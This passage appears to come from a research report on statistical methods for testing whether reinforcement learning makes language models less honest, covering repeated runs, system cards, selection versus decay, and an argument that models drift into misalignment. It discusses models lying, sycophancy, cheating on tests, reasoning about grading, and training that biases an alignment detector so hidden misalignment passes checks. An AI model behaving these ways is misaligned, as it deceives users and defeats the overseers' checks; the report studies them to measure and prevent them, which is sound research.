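Reducing each run to one score is simple and works well when every run answers the same questions. A *mixed-effects model* can also handle missing answers and unequal groups, and it estimates the sources of variation separately. Its *fixed effects* are the particular influences a researcher wants to compare, and its *random effects* are influences sampled from a larger population.

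Mandujano Reyes uses this approach to compare several language models on shared questions, with the models as fixed effects and the questions as random ones. For two models it reproduces Miller's paired test. It has no term for training runs, because the comparison concerns those particular models. A researcher who wants to compare recipes can add one:

score = overall average + recipe + run + question + (recipe × question) + remainder

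The recipe is a fixed effect, and the run, question and recipe × question terms are random effects. The run term captures differences in honesty between runs of the same recipe. The question term captures the fact that some questions make every model more likely to lie, and the recipe × question term captures the fact that a recipe can do more damage on some topics than on others. Fitting the statistical model gives a variance for each random effect, which the researcher can use to decide whether to spend the remaining budget on runs or on questions.

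Leaving a term out of the statistical model can make the standard error too large or too small. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself, and the standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired test. Leaving out the run term has the opposite effect. The model then treats all the answers from one run as independent evidence about the recipe, which makes the result look far more precise than it is.

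The run term can also drop out of the model without the researcher noticing. In a simulation with weakly related questions, Mandujano Reyes found that the software could estimate the variance between groups as zero, which is equivalent to leaving the groups out of the model. The same can happen with three or four runs, even when the runs differ. Researchers can catch this by looking at the estimated run variance and checking the result against a plain t-test on the run averages. Standard small-sample corrections, such as the Kenward–Roger method, help account for uncertainty in the estimated variances, but they can't make up for having too few runs.

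### Earlier lessons from games and robots

Researchers who train agents for games and simulated robots ran into this problem well before language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with different seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues urged researchers who can do only a few runs to report intervals instead of single averages.

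Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms still depend on their starting values and can settle on a poor policy with no sign that anything is wrong.

Faster simulators now let researchers measure how much each extra seed helps. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks that pair a reward with a safety cost, such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. They ran eight algorithms with 20 seeds on every task. With two seeds, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the average final score on either side of that average. This fell to about 40% with three seeds and 22% with five.

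Adding seeds beyond five narrowed the confidence intervals only slightly on most tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results. The small-sample correction would explain some of the early narrowing. A 95% interval based on the t-distribution extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the mean with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader who saw only those three runs could not have known that the agreement was luck. Even with 20 seeds, the interval on the hardest tasks was still about 30% of the average, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

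Five seeds can be enough for robot benchmarks when the algorithms differ enormously, but this doesn't show that five are enough for honesty. For an honesty score of 80%, an interval of 22% of the score either side would extend nearly 18 points each way, which is too wide to detect a 3-point fall.

Running more seeds at the same settings also can't show how much a result depends on those settings. On one task, lowering one PPO setting, which limits the size of each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had previously scored higher. A claim that reinforcement learning in general erodes honesty therefore needs a sample of recipes as well as several runs of each.

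### When a run costs too much to repeat

The recipes that matter most are used in the largest training runs, which nobody is likely to repeat sixteen times, or even twice. Researchers can still learn about these recipes with less expensive methods, though each method supports a narrower claim.

A team can save the full training state at 80% of one run, then train five copies from there to the end with different seeds. This takes as much compute as 0.8 + 5 × 0.2, or 1.8, full runs. The spread between the copies shows how much chance matters in the last fifth of training. It leaves out variation from earlier in training, so it will usually understate the full run-to-run variance. Feng and colleagues branched continuations halfway through training, and these typically showed less than a third of the variance between complete runs.

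Branching is better suited to comparing two versions of the final stage. The team can give half the copies one reward and half another, and because all the copies share the same history, differences in earlier training can't explain the result. The conclusion still applies only to that checkpoint. If the model had picked up a habit of bluffing by then, both rewards might affect that habit in ways they wouldn't in a fresh run.

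Another option is to repeat the recipe on small models and use their standard deviation for the large one. Suppose the small runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the score in a single large run falls by 12. If large runs vary as much as small ones do, the 95% interval for the recipe's average effect is about −22 to −2, which is evidence of a decline. A 4-point fall would be very weak evidence, because it is smaller than one standard deviation.

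Whether large runs vary as much as small ones is an open question. In Feng and colleagues' results, admissions of failure varied more between runs of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models than between runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The largest model had a somewhat different set-up, but these results give no sign that larger models vary less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If that happens, both the average effect and the spread measured on small models could be wrong for large ones.

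Developers also have experience with their earlier models, and Anthropic relies partly on this to argue that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its current models. Earlier models are a kind of repeat run and, unlike small-scale repeats, are about the same size as the current models. But the recipe changes each time, often in ways meant to affect the traits being measured, and a developer has only a handful of such models, too few to rule out even a fairly common failure. The argument is stronger alongside other evidence, and Anthropic combines it with tests of deliberately harmful training processes and a direct assessment of the models.

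Finally, a researcher can limit the claim to one run, such as "between these two checkpoints, this model became 3 points less honest". Supporting that claim takes many questions but no further runs. It is usually the claim that matters to a developer deciding whether to release the model, because people will use this model and not the average of the models that the recipe might have produced. A drop in a single run is not enough to claim that reinforcement learning *reduces* honesty. Reporting the drop as the result of one run takes no extra work, and it lets other teams add their own runs to the evidence.

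### Reading a system card

Developers publish safety test results for new models in documents called system cards, which usually compare a model with its predecessor. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that both models match or exceed Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests.

When a developer trains one model with each recipe, a 5-point gain in honesty on a large test can be convincing evidence that the new model is more honest than the old one. It is weak evidence that the new recipe is better, because the seed changed along with the recipe. If scores from runs of each recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 7.1 points from this source alone, however many questions the developer asks.

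Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The revision also clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI constructed after training. This matters because a developer who watches a test throughout training may choose settings or checkpoints that happen to do well on it. The card also covers *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, during training as well as in evaluations.

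A score can also change a great deal before release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's next flagship. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused the requests in one misuse test when the external safety filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the full production safeguards, all variants refused throughout. The variants shared an underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, so the seed did not cause the change. Someone comparing the first variant's score with an older model's could still have mistaken a difference in configuration for an effect of training.

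To use a card's honesty scores as evidence about training, a reader would need to know each score's exact checkpoint and configuration, the number of runs behind it, and whether its interval was calculated over questions, repeated answers or runs. The three kinds of interval can look identical on a chart, but only an interval over runs shows how much a recipe's results vary.

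## Telling selection, decay and random wandering apart

Several runs can show that a recipe lowers honesty on average, but not whether the cause is selection or decay. In selection, dishonest answers receive more reward than honest answers to the same prompts, while in decay, honesty falls even though the reward does not depend on it. A recipe can produce both at once, along with random wandering.

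### Selection as a covariance

Consider a model that answers a prompt by picking from a list of separate answers, with probability π(y) for answer y. In an idealised training step, each probability changes in proportion to the answer's advantage:

π′(y) = π(y) × [1 + η(r(y) − r̄)]

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Let s(y) be 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. The honesty rate h is then the sum of π(y)s(y) over all answers. Multiplying the equation by s(y) and summing gives

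h′ − h = η × (average of s × r − h × r̄) = η × Cov(s, r)

So the expected change in honesty is proportional to the covariance between honesty and reward. For a yes-or-no trait,

Cov(s, r) = h(1 − h) × (average reward of honest answers − average reward of dishonest answers)

If 80% of answers are honest and earn 0.50 on average, while the rest earn 0.55, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.008. The average reward is 0.51, so honest answers have an average advantage of −0.01 and dishonest ones +0.04, which gives the same covariance, 0.8 × (−0.01) = −0.008. With η at 1, one step would lower the share of honest answers from 80% to 79.2%. Real steps are much smaller, but they add up. With η at 0.1 and the same rewards throughout, the share would fall to about 71% after 100 steps.

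*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same relation for weak optimisation and tests its direction. The researchers used public reward models to score replies to prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, comparing 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This experiment selected among finished replies and did not repeat any training runs. The paper also shows that under strong optimisation, a few replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction that the averages predict.

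GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant covariance is the one within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Pooling all the answers can give a misleading covariance. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an average reward of 0.9 and 70% of answers honest, and half are hard, with an average reward of 0.1 and 90% of answers honest. Within each kind of problem, honesty makes no difference to the reward. The pooled covariance is −0.04, five times as large as in the example above, even though there is no selection on honesty.

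Training a real network adjusts the scores that determine its probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a plain update to these scores, the change is multiplied by an extra factor of h(1 − h). The direction stays the same, but traits near 0% or 100% move much more slowly. At exactly 0% or 100%, selection can't move them at all, because there is no variation to select from.

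### How a trait can change when the reward ignores it

In the idealised model, nothing links one prompt to another, and a trait with zero covariance has no expected change. But a language model uses the same parameters for everything, so a step that improves its mathematics also slightly alters its answers about poverty rates. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate the effect on a test question, to a first approximation, by adding up the pushes from all the training questions, each weighted by how closely its effect on the parameters lines up with the test question's.

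Decay could arise, for example, if mathematics training slightly reduces honesty in every run, even if no dishonest answer ever received more reward than an honest one. If the direction of the change depends on which answers a run happened to sample, the result is random wandering.

The training algorithm can also change a model in a consistent direction when the reward does not favour one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models with coin-flip rewards, which on average cannot covary with any trait. The models' answers became less diverse because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how much one update can raise a word's probability, although a standard approximation based on covariance predicts no change. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. The same asymmetry might make an uncommon behaviour rarer,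 though this result concerns diversity rather than honesty.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, 2026) use a different covariance from the one above. They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population, also describes training. If a trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, the change in its average over a training step equals its covariance with ω, the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

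This equation holds whatever caused the probabilities to change. If honesty decays, dishonest answers have become more probable, so honesty's covariance with ω is negative, as it would be if selection had caused the decline. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes. To find the cause, a researcher needs the covariance with reward.

### What repeated runs should show

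| | Average over runs | Spread between runs | If honest and dishonest answers earned the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wandering | Stays near the start | Grows | No systematic difference |
| Selection | Moves | Can grow or shrink | The average would stop moving |
| Decay | Falls | Can grow or shrink | The average would still fall |

Random wandering can lead a single run to favor one or a few answers over others that earn the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which three words started with equal probabilities and earned equal rewards. One word gained a lead through chance in the sampling and came to dominate. The others became so rare that the model stopped sampling them, so they could not recover. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives a similar result for GRPO, where noise from small batches makes a model wander among equally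 correct answers until it settles on one or a few.

If honesty wandered randomly from 80% until every run was either always or never honest, and the average across runs stayed at 80%, a fifth of the runs would end at 0%. The standard deviation across runs would be 40 percentage points. In practice, the average may shift gradually towards the more common behaviour, since Rad and colleagues calculate that the most common of several equally good answers tends to displace the others.

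The twenty Countdown runs of Feng and colleagues look largely like random wandering, since as many ended above the starting rate of admitting failure as below it. If every step added independent noise, the spread would grow with the square root of the number of steps, from 14 points at step 150 to about 20 at step 300, close to the actual 18.5. But a run's position at step 150 would also have a correlation of about 0.7 with its final position, and it actually predicted the final position poorly, so the process must be more complicated than independent noise at each step.

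When the average over runs moves by much more than its standard error, random wandering alone is unlikely to explain the change. Selection and decay both remain possible, and more runs of the same recipe cannot distinguish between them.

### Changing what honesty earns

Separating selection from decay requires comparing rewards that differ only in what honesty earns. In mathematics training, a good neutral condition keeps the original reward and adjusts it just enough that honest and dishonest answers earn the same on average. Replacing the reward with random numbers would also remove any selection against honesty, but it would remove most of the learning too. If learning mathematics was what made honesty decay, the decay would then disappear, and the researcher would wrongly attribute it to selection.

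In a hypothetical experiment, five runs use the original reward, under which dishonest answers earn slightly more, and five use a neutral one.

| Reward | Change in honesty in each run (points) | Average | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −9, −7, −4, −4, −1 | −5.0 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Neutral | −6, −4, −3, +1, +2 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Original minus neutral | – | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.18 |

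The fall is significant under one reward and not under the other, but this doesn't show that the reward caused it, because each test compares an average change with zero rather than with the other average. The difference between the two changes, which statisticians call the *interaction*, has a standard error of √(1.38² + 1.52²), or about 2 points. This is larger than the standard error of either average because both averages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7.7 to +1.7 points, so the reward may have made no difference.

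An interaction, here the difference between the changes under two rewards, takes more runs to measure than a change under one reward. If runs vary equally under both rewards, measuring the difference as precisely as a single change takes four times as many runs in total. If the difference is also half as large as the single change, detecting it takes sixteen times as many runs as detecting that change.

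Testing several reward gaps gives stronger evidence and can separate selection from decay within one recipe. Suppose honesty rises by 1 point on average when dishonest answers earn 0.05 less than honest ones, and falls by 3 points when they earn the same, 7 when they earn 0.05 more and 11 when they earn 0.10 more. Each extra 0.05 lowers honesty by 4 points, which is selection. The 3-point fall when the rewards are equal is decay. When dishonest answers earn 0.05 more, the 7-point fall is therefore 4 points of selection and 3 of decay.

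Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on sycophancy. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions, with a user's suggested answer in each prompt. They based the reward only on correctness but varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, which changed how much reward a model could get by copying it. They did three runs at each setting and three without suggestions.

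The models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training on models whose training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without suggestions. At 25%, copying earns no more than guessing, so a general slide towards agreement would have shown up in this condition. The result strongly suggests selection, though the response was more like a jump than a steady increase, because the models at 50%, 75% and 90% ended up following wrong suggestions about equally often. Larger reward gaps should therefore produce changes at least as large, but not necessarily in a straight line.

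Within each seed, Soubki and colleagues also gave every condition the same questions in the same order. This matching can reduce the uncertainty in the estimated difference between conditions, but only if runs with the same seed end up alike. Tiny differences between runs can grow, so researchers should check that same-seed runs have similar results before relying on the matching.

### Measuring the covariance in training

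A more direct test uses the training answers. A researcher can save the sampled answers with their rewards and have a judge label each answer honest or dishonest. The researcher then calculates the covariance between reward and label within each prompt's answers and averages it over prompts. The variation between prompts gives the standard error.

Detecting the covariance of −0.008 from the earlier example would take about 700 prompts with eight answers each, if about half the answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. That is 5,600 answers, about a thousandth of the number in DeepSeek's run, and generating them would take far less compute than doing more runs. However, the estimate applies only to the run and the stage of training that the answers came from.

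If the judge mislabels 10% of honest answers and 10% of dishonest ones, the measured covariance between honesty and reward shrinks by a fifth, which makes selection look weaker than it is. The problem is worse if the judge tends to label wrong answers as dishonest, because that creates a covariance with reward where none exists.

Soubki and colleagues provide some evidence that correlation with reward predicts whether a pattern of internal activity strengthens or weakens during training. They tracked 15 such patterns in a model learning school mathematics. Over three runs of 20 steps, the five patterns most associated with correct answers generally became stronger, the five most associated with wrong answers generally became weaker, and five unrelated patterns stayed near their starting levels overall. However, they calculated the correlations across answers to different questions, so some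 of the correlations may reflect how hard the questions were.

Often the training answers don't show the trait at all. A solution to an algebra problem contains no opportunity to lie about the US poverty rate, so a fall in that kind of honesty must come through parameters the two tasks share. The fall may still depend on the reward. If training rewards cheating on programming tests and the model then lies more elsewhere, that is selection for cheating with a side effect on honesty. Comparing runs that reward cheating with runs that don't would test this.

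### Cases that can mislead

A control's score can also change during training, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction. That change estimates the effect of training without the reward contrast, and the difference between the conditions estimates the effect of the contrast. The control therefore needs several runs too, since treating a single control score as exact ignores much of the uncertainty.

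A trait that starts near 100% can fall much further than it can rise. The *log-odds* of honesty, the natural logarithm of h/(1 − h), has no upper limit, so random changes may be more symmetrical on that scale. If a model starts at 99% honesty, and half its runs rise by 2 units of log-odds while half fall by 2, the runs end at 99.9% and 93%. Average honesty falls to 96.5% even though the changes in log-odds average zero.

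The same effect occurs further from the limit. Feng and colleagues' runs started at 68%, and a symmetrical spread of the size they observed would lower the average by about 3 points, more than half of the fall they measured. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting how many runs rose and how many fell, and by using a test on which the starting model scores nearer the middle of the scale.

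Repeating runs also can't remove a cause that every run shares. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The risky advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse most of this, and the model then appeared to stay aligned even through another phase of risky advice.

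Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again after training on risky advice, and the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared. New seeds would not have exposed the problem, because every run would have used the same mismatched data. In reinforcement learning, a judge that mis-scores long answers could likewise produce a false decline in every run. Scoring answers of similar length, or using a second judge, would help detect this.

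Finally, selection can stop before training does, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows this for groups of three in which answers earn reward by matching the majority, so only groups split two to one contribute to learning. If a model learns early to cheat successfully on almost every problem, the covariance between cheating and reward will be close to zero from then on. A researcher who measured it only at the end of training might attribute the earlier loss of honesty to decay, so the covariance has to be measured while the trait is changing.

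### The argument that models drift

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, examine an argument that decay is what we should expect by default. Their hypothesis is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. (By "drift" they mean change towards misalignment, whereas biologists use "genetic drift" for random wandering.) The argument has five premises:

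1. Alignment is a very specific configuration. Random changes to a model's weights or memory therefore tend to destroy it, much as random molecular motion cools a warm pot.
2. Selecting for models that pass a fixed test works only for a while, because models eventually find the test's flaws.
3. There are many more possible models that are misaligned but appear aligned than models that really are aligned.
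4. Training can move from one group to the other without passing through models that perform noticeably worse.
5. After many steps, training is more likely to end in the larger group, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues include premises 3 to 5, the counting argument, to answer an objection they raise themselves. The objection is that hidden misalignment is also a very specific configuration, so the first premise alone gives no reason to expect models to move towards it rather than away from it. The counting argument gives a reason, but they know of no tests of its premises. They think the overall hypothesis is probably false for current models.

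A reader of the essay objected that damage to a model's fine-tuning would most likely return it towards its behaviour after pretraining. The resulting behaviour might be incoherent and sometimes bad, but the model wouldn't be pursuing a hidden goal. The reader added that misalignment produced by reinforcement learning on some other goal isn't drift. This report would call it selection or a side effect of selection.

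A simple simulation by Clymer and colleagues, in which training can change both a model's alignment and the detector that measures it, gives the second premise some support. Random errors in the detector were enough to make training bias it towards reporting alignment, which let real misalignment accumulate. But when they penalized biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. In another simulation, with 10,000 agents, removing those caught misbehaving left mostly agents that changed slowly. Alignment then fell only logarithmically with the number of selection steps, so even if the hypothesis is true, the process might be too slow to matter.

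Repeated runs are best suited to testing premise 5. A researcher could start several runs from an honest model and several from a dishonest one, with a reward that favours neither honesty nor dishonesty. Under random wandering, each group's average should stay near its starting point. If premise 5 is right and dishonest models are more common than honest ones, the honest models should become dishonest while the dishonest ones stay as they are. If both groups moved towards the middle, training would be weakening whatever disposition the model had, which would count against the hypothesis.

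Researchers could also use repeated runs to test premise 2, by training against a fixed detector and checking the results with a different one. Runs from one or two starting points reveal little about premises 3 and 4, which concern the whole space of possible models. A model that hides its misalignment also passes ordinary honesty tests by definition, so the experiment would need models in which the researchers had planted hidden faults.

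### The minimum evidence for each verdict

To write that a recipe *selected against* honesty, a researcher needs:

- an average fall over several independent runs, tested with the run as the unit
- a smaller fall, or none, when honest and dishonest answers earn the same, with the difference between the two conditions tested directly
- a negative covariance between honesty and reward within prompts, measured while honesty was falling, with an interval that excludes zero

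The first two results show that the reward contributed to the fall. The covariance shows that it did so by favouring dishonest answers.

To claim that honesty *decayed*, a researcher needs to show that average honesty still falls when the reward is neutral, and the interval for that fall must exclude zero. The covariance must also be too small to explain the fall. Showing this requires an equivalence bound, because a non-significant result is not enough. The fall should also appear when a second judge scores the answers and when answers of similar length are compared.

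To report *no change found*, a study needs an equivalence bound that is calculated over runs and is smaller than a limit set in advance. It should also report the spread between runs, since the average can stay stable while individual runs change a lot in opposite directions. For the twenty runs of Feng and colleagues, the bound is about 12 points, so they can rule out only changes in the average larger than that.
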